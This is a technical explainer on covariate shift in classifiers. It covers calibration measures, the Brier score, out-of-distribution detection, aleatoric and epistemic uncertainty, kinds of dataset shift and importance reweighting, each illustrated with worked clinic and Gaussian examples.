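# Covariate shift and the testing of classifier uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs

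## Classifiers, confidence and inputs unlike the training data

Covariate shift occurs when a trained model receives inputs from a different distribution than its training data, while the relation between an input and its correct label stays the same. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Snoek and Nado (2020) give blurred camera lenses and degrading sensors as typical causes. They also mention neural networks that detect pneumonia in chest x-rays. The networks' accuracy varied widely on images from new hospitals, partly because hospitals take x-rays in slightly different ways.

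Statisticians named covariate shift in 2000 while studying how to correct biased samples. Since about 2019, machine learning researchers have also used it to test classifiers, by altering the inputs and checking whether a classifier's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

### What a classifier learns

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image, and assigns it one label y from a fixed list. Its designers train it on pairs of inputs and labels, which they treat as independent draws from a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability that x and y occur together. The classifier learns from these pairs to estimate p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. Statisticians call the input variables covariates, which is where the term "covariate shift" comes from.

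Every joint distribution factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(y|x)\,p(x) = p(x|y)\,p(y)$$

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a certain disease, and 80 of the sick and 180 of the healthy have a fever. The share of patients who are both sick and feverish is 0.08, which we can calculate in two ways. If we start from the input (fever), we multiply the 26% of patients who have a fever by the share of those who are sick, 80 out of 260, to get 0.26 × 0.308. If we start from the label (disease), we multiply the 10% of patients who are sick by the 80% of those who have a fever, to get 0.1 × 0.8.

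The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y can be written as p(y|x)p(x) or p(x|y)p(y), and both are mathematically valid. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) choose between them according to whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs. In credit card fraud, the user's behaviour determines whether the label is "fraud", so they write p(y|x)p(x). In medical diagnosis, the disease produces the symptoms, so they write p(x|y)p(y).

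The choice matters when something changes, because it suggests which factor will stay the same. Suppose the disease becomes twice as common at the clinic, while fever remains as frequent as before among the sick and among the healthy. There are now 160 feverish sick patients and 160 feverish healthy ones, so a feverish patient's chance of being sick has risen from 31% to 50%, and a classifier that learned 31% is now wrong.

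### Confidence and entropy

A neural network classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p(y=k|x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier for cats, dogs and horses might compute the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for horse. The confidence is the largest probability, 0.67.

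Predictive entropy, −Σ p ln p, depends on all three class probabilities and equals 0.83 here. It ranges from 0, when one class has probability 1, to ln 3 (about 1.10), when all three classes are equally likely.

Doubling the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the classes in the same order but raises the confidence to 0.87 and lowers the entropy to 0.44. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute many overconfident predictions to the softmax's fast-growing exponential, because small additions to the logits can change the probabilities substantially.

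Softmax probabilities also sum to one over the listed classes, whatever the input. Snoek and Nado ask whether a cat-versus-dog classifier would give both classes a low probability when shown an airplane. A softmax classifier can't, because the larger of two probabilities that sum to one is at least 0.5. Its least confident output is an even split, which is also the right output for a photograph of a cat or dog that is too dark to tell which.

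### Calibration and the Brier score

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Formally, P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p for every p, where ŷ is the predicted label, y is the true label and p̂ is the confidence.

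No finite test set can check this at every value of p, so researchers sort the n predictions into bins by confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where acc is the share of correct predictions in bin B_m and conf is the average confidence there.

An accurate classifier can still be poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy, while an older five-layer network was less accurate but close to calibrated. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so a network can be overconfident even without distribution shift.

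The Brier score can be computed for a single prediction. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind Snoek and Nado's article, defines it as the squared difference between each class's predicted probability and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others), averaged over the classes. Lower scores are better. With two classes and confidence c, a correct prediction scores (1 − c)² and a wrong one scores c².

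Ten predictions are enough to see the two measures disagree. Let a classifier label five cats and five dogs. On five of the images its confidence is 0.9 and it gets four right; on the other five its confidence is 0.6 and it gets three right. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{5}{10}|0.8-0.9| + \tfrac{5}{10}|0.6-0.6| = 0.05$$

$$\text{Brier} = \tfrac{1}{10}\bigl[4(0.01) + 0.81 + 3(0.16) + 2(0.36)\bigr] = 0.205$$

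A program could ignore the image, output 0.5 for each class and always answer "cat". It would be right on half the images, just as its confidence implies, so its ECE would be 0. Its Brier score would be 0.25. This useless program would have a better ECE than the classifier but a worse Brier score.

The Brier score gets this right because it is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster who believes in a distribution Q gets the best expected score by forecasting Q, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. (They treat scores as rewards to maximise; the Brier score here is a loss to minimise.) For two classes the proof takes one line. If the true probability of "cat" is q and the forecast is r, the expected score is

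$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = (r-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster controls only the term (r − q)², which is zero only when r = q. The remaining term, q(1 − q), comes from the randomness of the label.

Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't distinguish the true probabilities from a constant forecast of the base rate, because both have zero calibration error given unlimited data. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of forecasting Seattle's July 4 temperature from the historical record for that date. The forecast is calibrated by construction, but it often lacks what they call sharpness, meaning it is too spread out to be of much use.

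On a finite sample, reporting the true probabilities can even worsen a forecaster's score. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers T events with distinct true probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 has an expected ECE that shrinks like 1/√T. A forecaster who reports every true probability exactly has an ECE of at least 1/3 however large T grows, because each event forms its own group and its outcome, 0 or 1, lies at least 1/3 from the forecast. This is the extreme case, without bins, but the paper shows that binned versions can also favour the constant forecast.

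Hartline and colleagues construct a truthful calibration error for two-class forecasts, meaning one that rewards forecasters for reporting their true probabilities. For T forecasts, the measure splits them at a random boundary, squares the total error on each side, adds the squares, divides by T², and averages over boundaries. Expected calibration error (ECE) for classifiers with many classes usually uses only the confidence in the top class. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) proves that a truthful two-class measure stops being truthful when applied to that confidence alone.

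The Brier score has its own drawback on shifted inputs because it mixes accuracy with calibration. If blur makes images harder to classify, the score gets worse even when confidence falls exactly as much as accuracy does. Ovadia and colleagues report both measures, which seems sensible.

Calibration also depends as much on the sample as on the classifier. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, point out that a classifier can't in general be calibrated for two samples with different class proportions. In the clinic example, 31% was the calibrated answer for feverish patients until the disease became more common.

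### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together, whereas out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to flag individual inputs that did not come from the training distribution. A detector scores each input and compares the score with a threshold, which whoever deploys the detector chooses by weighing false alarms against misses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes two common families of detector that rely on a trained classifier. One computes its score from the classifier's output, and the other uses the classifier's internal features.

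The standard output-based score is the classifier's confidence, called the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline that flags an input if the confidence falls below a threshold.

AUROC measures how well a detector performs without fixing a threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that the detector ranks a random out-of-distribution input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a detector treats lower confidence as more unusual, and three familiar images get confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 while two unfamiliar ones get 0.92 and 0.55. The unfamiliar image has the lower confidence in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

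AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ranked, so a detector can do well even when the confidences are far too high. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. The AUROC was still 0.90, because real digits mostly got higher confidence than noise did. The method did much worse with a program that labels parts of speech, which was trained on newspaper text and tested on blogs. The program's average confidence on the blogs was 93%, and the AUROC was 0.61. This was a hard case because blog prose is close to newspaper prose, but it was perhaps more realistic than random noise.

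For the feature-based family, the usual example is a score that Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built on the Mahalanobis distance. Before a network computes its logits, it turns the input into a list of numbers f(x), its features. Lee and colleagues compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class over the training data, and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that records how features spread around those averages. The score is

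$$M(x) = \max_c\; -(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The Mahalanobis score is minus the squared distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, with distance in each direction measured relative to the spread of the training data in that direction. Suppose the training features have a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along another, uncorrelated axis. A displacement of 2 then adds 1 to the squared distance if it is along the first axis and 16 if it is along the second.

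Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used photographs of house numbers as the OOD inputs. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.899, and the plain Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.939. The researchers raised the latter to 0.991 by slightly adjusting each input before scoring and using a weighted sum of scores from several layers, with the weights fitted on separate validation samples. These two additions produced most of the gain over maximum softmax probability.

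### Two sources of uncertainty

A classifier can assign equal probability to two classes for different reasons. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give two examples. Even the best model of a coin toss can only give probabilities for heads and tails, and this uncertainty is called aleatoric because it comes from chance. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle it. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge.

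The usual way to measure the two uses several models, or a distribution over models, in place of one:

$$\underbrace{H\bigl(\mathbb{E}[p(y|x,\theta)]\bigr)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(p(y|x,\theta))\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here H is entropy, θ is a model's parameters, the averages are over models, and the mutual information I measures how much the models disagree. If two models both give cat and dog probabilities of 0.5, the total uncertainty is ln 2 and all of it is aleatoric. If one model gives cat a probability of 1 and the other gives dog a probability of 1, their average is still 0.5 for each class and the total is still ln 2, but all of it is epistemic. The averaged prediction has a confidence of 0.5 in both cases.

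Many researchers expect epistemic uncertainty to rise on unfamiliar inputs. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) list that expectation among the misleading implications of the standard view, and argue that the field uses "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct quantities. They advise treating the mutual information as an estimate, sometimes a very inaccurate one, of how far uncertainty would fall with more data.

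In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) disputes the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data removes. In Young's counterexample, every training input is x = 0, where labels are coin flips, while at x = 1 the label always equals a hidden bit. Data from x = 0 carries no information about the bit, so the epistemic uncertainty at x = 1 stays at ln 2 however much is collected, but a single labelled example from x = 1 removes it. The rule that links inputs to labels stays the same while the inputs shift to a value the training data did not cover.

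### What a test has to assume

This section covers whether a classifier's own uncertainty can show that its inputs have changed, and what a tester must assume for the result to be meaningful. Snoek and Nado write that, ideally, uncertainty under covariate shift would rise in proportion to the loss of accuracy. Measuring accuracy requires correct labels for the changed inputs, so the available tests divide into those that use such labels and those that don't.

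Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers on two kinds of shifted input. First, they blurred, rotated or otherwise distorted test images, which they call covariate shift. They kept the original labels, so they could compute accuracy, ECE and Brier scores, but these scores depend on the assumption that the labels are still correct after distortion. They also tested the classifiers on images from entirely different datasets. None of the available labels was correct for these images, so they could report only how confident the classifiers were.

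## What covariate shift assumes, and what it does not

The definition of covariate shift has two clauses:

$$p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(y|x) = p_{\text{test}}(y|x)$$

The first clause lets the mix of inputs change in any way. The second requires each input to keep the same probability of having each label. A tester can check the first clause by comparing two collections of inputs, but checking the second requires labels, which are usually missing in deployment.

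The definition of covariate shift puts no condition on the classifier. The classifier may have learned p(y|x) badly, and even one that has learned it perfectly can lose accuracy under covariate shift.

### A shift that hurts a perfect classifier

Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate the definition with a single input x. In training, half of the inputs come from a Gaussian centred at −2 and half from one centred at 2, each with variance 0.5. In the test data the centres move inwards to −1 and 1. The label follows the same rule throughout:

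$$p(y=1|x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x/0.2}}$$

At x = 0 the label is a coin flip, while at x = 0.5 it is already 1 with probability 0.92. The best possible classifier answers 1 when x is positive and 0 when x is negative, and its chance of error at x is the probability of the less likely label. Averaged over the inputs, the lowest achievable error is

$$\int p(x)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{|x|/0.2}}\,dx$$

The classifier's error rate is 0.5% on the training inputs and 6.2% on the test inputs. The error is higher on the test inputs because 22% of them lie within 0.5 of zero, where the labels are most uncertain, compared with only 1.7% of training inputs. Retraining can't reduce the error, since the classifier was already the best one available.

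A classifier that had learned p(y|x) exactly would also handle this shift well in another sense. Its average confidence would fall from 99.5% to 93.8%, matching the fall in its accuracy, which Snoek and Nado describe as ideal. The same holds for any covariate shift, because the true p(y|x) is calibrated on every mix of inputs. We can't tell from the definition of covariate shift whether a trained network approximates p(y|x) closely enough to share this property.

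When there are two classes and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best decision boundary lies where p(y=1|x) = 0.5. Covariate shift leaves p(y|x) unchanged, so it can't move that boundary. Moreno-Torres and colleagues nevertheless offer their second example as a covariate shift that does. In their training data, each class follows its own Gaussian, one centred at −1.5 and the other at 1.5, and in the test data the second centre moves to 0.5. If each class keeps to its own Gaussian, the boundary moves from 0 to −0.5, but p(y|x) changes too. At x = −0.25, the probability of class 1 rises from 18% to 73%. A boundary that a classifier has *learned* may still be a poor one for the test inputs, even when p(y|x) is fixed.

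### One clinic, four shifts

The clinic from the previous section can undergo each of the main kinds of shift. Its classifier sees only whether a patient has a fever, and learned from these 1,000 patients:

| Training | Sick | Healthy | Share sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 80 | 180 | 30.8% |
| No fever | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |

Suppose the clinic gets crowded and begins to admit every feverish patient but only about a third of the others, going by temperature alone. Among the next 1,000 patients, 520 have a fever. This is covariate shift:

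| Covariate shift | Sick | Healthy | Share sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 160 | 360 | 30.8% |
| No fever | 13 | 467 | 2.7% |

The last column hasn't changed, so the classifier's probabilities are still right. But the overall share of sick patients has risen from 10% to 17%. Covariate shift usually changes p(y), because p(y) is the average of p(y|x) weighted by p(x), and the shift changes p(x). (The two-Gaussian example is an exception, since its symmetry keeps p(y) at one half.) The patient example is an exception to the earlier observation by González and colleagues that a classifier can't in general be calibrated for two samples with different class proportions.

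Label shift changes p(y) and keeps p(x|y) the same, as when the disease became twice as common in the previous section:

| Label shift | Sick | Healthy | Share sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 160 | 160 | 50.0% |
| No fever | 40 | 640 | 5.9% |

Now 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy have a fever, as in training, but both figures in the last column have changed. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds of being sick change by the same factor as the overall odds. The overall odds rose from 100:900 to 200:800, a factor of 2.25, so a feverish patient's odds rose from 80:180 to 1:1.

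The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes that the covariate shift assumption holds even when labels cause inputs, provided the input determines the label with certainty. The odds of a label given the input are then zero or infinite, so multiplying them has no effect, and label shift and covariate shift can both hold for the same data.

In concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes. Say that doctors adopt a broader definition of the disease while the same sort of patients keep coming:

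| Concept shift | Sick | Healthy | Share sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 130 | 130 | 50.0% |
| No fever | 37 | 703 | 5.0% |

A feverish patient has a 50% chance of being sick in this example of concept shift, as in the label shift example. But here fever is exactly as common as in training, so nobody looking only at temperatures would notice the shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift, when inputs cause labels, as a change in p(y|x) that leaves p(x) unchanged. Without the restriction on p(x), most label shifts would also count as concept shifts.

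Finally, a new infection may arrive that the training data did not contain:

| Semantic shift | Sick | Healthy | New infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 72 | 162 | 90 |
| No fever | 18 | 648 | 10 |

The classifier can still only choose between "sick" (with the old disease) and "healthy", and it gives each of the 100 feverish newcomers a 31% chance of the first and 69% of the second. Both labels are wrong for all of them. If we add "new infection" as a label, its probability for a feverish patient has risen from 0 to 28%, which violates the assumption that the probability of each label for a given input stays the same.

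### Several meanings of one term

Moreno-Torres and colleagues, including Chawla, proposed their definition in 2012 because the literature already contained several. The sentence they quote from the 2000 paper that introduced the term mentions only a change in the density of x. Another paper gave two definitions, one in which the training and test distributions may differ arbitrarily and one that also requires them to share a single p(y|x). Cieslak and Chawla reversed the usual definition, writing that covariate shift has occurred when p(y|x) differs.

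That paper's formal definition of label shift keeps p(x|y) fixed, which is standard, but its conclusion mistakenly describes it as a change in p(y) with p(y|x) fixed. Under that description, the crowded clinic above, where the share of sick patients rose to 17%, would count as label shift.

Writers on OOD detection have since used the term more loosely. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, counts adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a classifier), changes of domain and changes of style as covariate shift. It requires the *set* of labels to stay the same, which is much weaker than requiring the same p(y|x). The clinic's label shift would count as covariate shift under this definition, because fever became more frequent and the labels are still "sick" and "healthy". The survey contrasts covariate shift with "semantic (label) shift", by which it mainly means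 the arrival of new classes.

Recent papers define these terms differently. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the input distribution while the relation between input and target stays the same, and uses "semantic shift" for new classes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift the same way, but uses "semantic shift" for a change in the relation between input and target, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues would call concept shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change over time in how samples are distributed across the feature space, for example when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. It uses "semantic shift" for changes in the labels, including label shift. Readers of a result "under covariate shift"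 therefore have to check whether it assumes that the relation between input and target stays the same.

### Causes, effects and selection

Suppose the clinic has no diagnoses yet for this month's patients and knows only that 32% of them have a fever, up from 26%. If the disease has become more common and nothing else has changed, 20% of the patients are sick, and a patient with a fever has a 50% chance of being sick. If the change is instead a covariate shift, 11.7% are sick, and the chance for a patient with a fever is still 31%. Both explanations fit the temperature data equally well. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, concludes that choosing between the two models without test labels requires an additional assumption, and that causal reasoning can supply it.

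The causal reading of covariate shift goes back to Storkey (2009). Moreno-Torres and colleagues follow it and restrict the term to problems where the inputs cause the label. For example, if fewer people smoke, the distribution of inputs changes, but there is no obvious reason for a given smoker's risk of cancer to change. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, turn this intuition into the assumption that the mechanism producing an effect from its cause carries no information about how often each cause occurs. They find this plausible for a natural mechanism that works the same way whatever its inputs. Their example is the splicing of genetic sequences, where the basic machinery may be much the same across species although the sequences differ.

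When labels cause inputs, the same assumption implies that p(x|y) should stay fixed, while p(y|x) depends on how common each label is. Diseases and symptoms are the usual example, but Schölkopf and colleagues also include handwritten digits, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image.

Covariate shift assumes that the probability of each label given the image stays the same. In image classification, a change in how common the classes are can break this assumption. Suppose a pen stroke is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7. If 7s become three times as common relative to 1s, the chance that the stroke is a 7 rises from 50% to 75%. For a clearly written 7, the chance stays close to 100%. The assumption can therefore hold for clear images and fail for ambiguous ones, where a classifier's confidence matters most. Blur makes images more ambiguous, so the assumption is harder to satisfy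 for corrupted photographs than for clean ones.

Many problems have inputs of both kinds. A doctor might predict lung cancer from smoking, which is a cause, and coughing, which is an effect. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) analyses this situation for data from several domains, such as different hospitals. If u stands for the causes, v for the effects and p_d for probabilities in domain d, its assumption is

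$$p_d(u, y, v) = p_d(u)\;p(y|u)\;p(v|y)$$

Only the first factor depends on the domain. To get the probability of the label given all the inputs, we divide this product by its sum over y. The first factor is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and p(y|u, v) is the same in every domain. Covariate shift therefore holds even though some of the inputs are effects. This result assumes that the domains differ only in the distribution of the causes. Covariate shift fails if the hospitals also differ in how often cancer makes a patient cough.

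Covariate shift can also arise where inputs do not cause labels. Disease causes fever, but selecting patients by temperature in the crowded clinic still produced an exact covariate shift. Tasche proves more generally that when a sample is selected from a population, the two differ by covariate shift if and only if selection is independent of the label once the features are known. Moreno-Torres and colleagues therefore go too far in stating that covariate shift appears *only* where inputs cause labels, at least if the two equations are the definition.

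By the same rule, *Environment and Distribution Shift* misdescribes one of its examples as extreme covariate shift, when the example involves a severe change in p(y|x). A startup was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used blood from university students for its healthy group. It therefore chose its donors according to whether they were sick. In its data, nearly every sample with the hormone levels of an older man came from a patient, whereas among the men who would later take the test, many such samples would come from healthy people.

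### The choice of covariates

Whether the second clause holds also depends on which inputs are recorded. In the smoking example, suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have lung cancer, and that 60% of people with cancer and 10% of people without it have a cough, whether or not they smoke. A smoker with a cough then has a 60% chance of cancer, and a non-smoker with a cough has an 11% chance. These two figures are the same in a town where 20% of people smoke and in one where 60% do. If a classifier uses both smoking and cough as inputs, moving it from the first town to the second is pure covariate shift.

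Now suppose the records don't include smoking. Among people with a cough, 26% have cancer in the first town and 47% in the second, so the second clause fails, although neither the people nor the disease has changed from before. The difference between the towns is now a label shift, because cancer is more common in the second town (12.8% against 5.6%) while coughing is equally frequent in both towns among people with cancer, and also among people without it. Whether the move between towns is covariate shift or label shift therefore depends on whether the doctor asks about smoking.

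If we delete cough and keep smoking, the clause still holds, because a smoker's risk is 20% in both towns. But this depends on the kind of shift. Suppose a hospital admits everyone who coughs and half of those who don't. This is again covariate shift if we record both variables. If we record only smoking, the clause fails, because a smoker's risk rises from 20% to 27% among those admitted.

Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, works out when the loss of information is harmless. Let T(x) be whatever remains of the input after someone drops variables, rounds them or maps them to something simpler. Equality of p(y|T(x)) then follows for *every* covariate shift within the range of the training data exactly when

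$$p_{\text{train}}(y\,|\,T(x)) = p_{\text{train}}(y\,|\,x)$$

Statisticians call such a T sufficient. The condition is necessary because, without it, a shift in the inputs can change the chance of a positive given T. For example, T might give the same value to two inputs whose chances of being positive are 0.9 and 0.1. If the two are equally common in training, the chance of a positive given that value is 0.5. If the first becomes nine times as common as the second, the chance rises to 0.82.

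The most drastic way to compress an input is to keep only the classifier's answer. In Tasche's example, 30% of training cases are positive. Each case has a single input, which follows a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, centred at 1.5 for positives and at 0 for negatives. The test inputs follow a Gaussian centred at 2.5, with the same overall variance as the training inputs, and p(y|x) is unchanged. Averaging p(y|x) over the test inputs gives the correct share of positives, about 76%.

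Suppose an analyst instead records only whether x exceeds 1.31, the point where the two classes are equally likely in training. In the training data, 72% of the cases above this threshold and 17% of those below it were positive. In the test data, 84% of cases lie above it, so the analyst estimates that 0.84 × 0.72 + 0.16 × 0.17, or about 63%, are positive. But a larger share of the cases above the threshold are positive in the test data than in training, because they lie further above it, and the analyst did not record how far. Tasche plots the estimate for a range of thresholds, and it differs from the true share.

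Label shift doesn't have this weakness. If the distribution of exact temperatures among the sick stays the same, so does the share of the sick with a temperature above 38 degrees, and likewise for the healthy. Tasche calls covariate shift "fragile" by comparison. This matters in practice for neural networks, because the features a network computes from an image compress it. Covariate shift in the pixels is guaranteed to give covariate shift in the features only if the features keep everything that bears on p(y|x). Otherwise, it depends on the particular shift.

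The first clause also depends on the choice of covariates. In *Projection and Projectability*, the philosopher Corfield imagines handwritten digits in which the top left pixel is dark in 80% of training images and 20% of test images, and has no bearing on the digit. There is covariate shift as long as the pixel is an input. Cropping it out removes the shift if the rest of the image has the same distribution in the training and test sets.

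Corfield also considers the opposite step, adding variables until the second clause is true. If p(y|x) differs between two hospitals, we can make the hospital one of the inputs. The probability of each label given all the inputs can then stay fixed while only the distribution of the inputs changes. In the extreme, we could add a tag that marks each example as training or test. This would turn any shift into covariate shift, but it would be useless because no training example has the "test" tag.

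### Inputs that training never covers

The tag trick formally works because of how the definition treats inputs with zero training density. Suppose the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and always have label 1, while the test inputs lie between 2 and 3 and always have label 0. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) gives a measure-theoretic definition that this example meets, though one would hardly say that the relation between inputs and labels is the same in both sets. The definition requires a single function of x that gives the label probabilities in both the training and test distributions, except perhaps on inputs that have probability zero in the distribution concerned. A function that equals 1 up to x = 1 and 0 from x = 2 meets this requirement. When training and test inputs don't overlap, every pair of distributions satisfies the second clause of the definition, which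 requires the label probabilities given x to stay the same.

p_train(y|x) has no determinate value where no training input can occur. Training data can't reveal it, and labelled test data reveal only p_test(y|x). Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the average of such a conditional probability is arbitrary when taken over a distribution that extends beyond the training support. Any measure of concept shift that relies on that average is therefore arbitrary too.

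Corfield connects the difficulty to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Goodman called an object "grue" if it is observed before a certain time t and is green, or is not observed before t and is blue. All emeralds observed before t have been both green and grue. If the time of observation is an input and the training data stop at t, the data fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two hypotheses predict different colours for the first emerald observed after t. People expect green because of what they know about minerals and light. Similarly, a belief that p(y|x) stays the same in a region without training data has to rest on knowledge of the subject.

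The standard remedy is to add a support condition, which requires the training distribution to put positive probability wherever the test distribution does. Tasche makes this the main assumption of the 2026 paper and calls it "a rather strong assumption". Reweighting also needs it, since an input that could never appear in training would require an infinite importance weight.

Chen and Xia try to do without the condition. They pair training inputs with test inputs, choosing the pairing that minimizes the total distance plus a penalty that makes the best pairing unique. They then average the difference in label distributions over the pairs, instead of comparing label probabilities at the same x. This gives a sensible answer in the example with inputs between 0 and 1 and between 2 and 3, where the usual definition gives none. Every pair joins an input whose label is certainly 1 to one whose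 label is certainly 0, so the average difference is 1, the largest possible.

However, Chen and Xia's measure no longer isolates changes in p(y|x). Suppose we apply it, without the penalty, to the two Gaussians at the start of this section. Pairing the inputs in order from smallest to largest gives one of the lowest-cost pairings. The average difference in label probability is then 0.056, although p(y|x) is the same function in training and test, because the paired inputs lie at different distances from zero and labels are less certain nearer zero. The measure matches the usual one when the two input distributions are equal, but under covariate shift it also reflects how p(y|x) varies with x.

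Satisfying the support condition may not help much in practice. The two-Gaussian example satisfies it because a Gaussian density is positive everywhere. But on average, only about 0.2 of 100 training inputs would fall within 0.1 of zero, compared with about 4 of 100 test inputs. Tasche remarks in his 2022 paper on factorizable joint shift that events with such small training probabilities may look impossible to a practitioner. More training data would eventually supply labels near zero, but never for an input outside the support. With only 100 training inputs, though, the classifier's prediction is a guess in both cases.

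## Reweighting training data, and when it helps

Survey statisticians corrected for unrepresentative inputs long before covariate shift had a name. If a survey reaches half as many young people as it should, the analyst counts each young respondent twice. The same correction works for the crowded clinic, where 52% of patients have a fever, compared with 26% in the training data. Each feverish patient in the training data gets a weight of 0.52/0.26 = 2, and each patient without a fever gets 0.48/0.74, or about 0.65. The weighted share of sick patients is then

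$$\frac{80 \times 2 + 20 \times 0.65}{1000} = 0.173$$

This matches the crowded clinic's true share of 17%, although the calculation uses no diagnoses from that clinic.

Weighting by inputs doesn't work if people enter the sample because of their labels. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error*, considered regressions of women's wages, which economists can observe only for women who have jobs. Among women with the same education, those with low wage offers are more likely to stay at home, so the observed wages are too high at every level of education, and weighting by education can't fix that. Heckman instead estimated each woman's chance of having a job and added a term based on it to the wage regression. His problem is a case of covariate shift only if selection doesn't depend on the wage given the inputs, though later papers often cite his work as an early case.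 Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, more carefully write that sample selection bias "may also include a form of the covariate shift".

### The weighting identity

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, introduced the term and extended the survey method to fitting statistical models in general. The method rests on an identity. Let ℓ(x, y) be the loss of a fixed classifier on one example, and let w(x) = p_test(x)/p_train(x) be the importance weight. Then

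$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\ell] &= \int \sum_y \ell(x,y)\,p_{\text{test}}(y|x)\,p_{\text{test}}(x)\,dx \\
&= \int \sum_y \ell(x,y)\,p_{\text{train}}(y|x)\,p_{\text{test}}(x)\,dx \qquad \text{(equal conditionals)} \\
&= \int \sum_y \ell(x,y)\,p_{\text{train}}(y|x)\,w(x)\,p_{\text{train}}(x)\,dx \qquad \text{(shared support)} \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w(x)\,\ell]
\end{aligned}$$

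The derivation uses the second clause of the definition of covariate shift only in the line marked "equal conditionals". The line marked "shared support" requires that every input that can occur in the test data can also occur in training. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, state this condition before the identity. Suppose 10% of the test patients are children and the training data contain none. The weights then average 0.9 instead of 1, and the weighted loss stays the same however badly the classifier does on children.

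Unlike the left side of the identity, the right side requires no test labels, only training labels and the weights. An analyst can therefore train a model for the test inputs by minimizing the weighted average loss on the training examples.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the labels are numbers that follow y = x² plus noise. The training inputs come from a Gaussian centred at 0 and the test inputs from one centred at 1, both with variance 1. With unlimited training data, fitting a straight line by ordinary least squares gives y = 1, because the curve rises equally on both sides of zero. The best line for the test inputs is y = 2x. Weighted least squares converges to this line, even though all the labels come from the training distribution.

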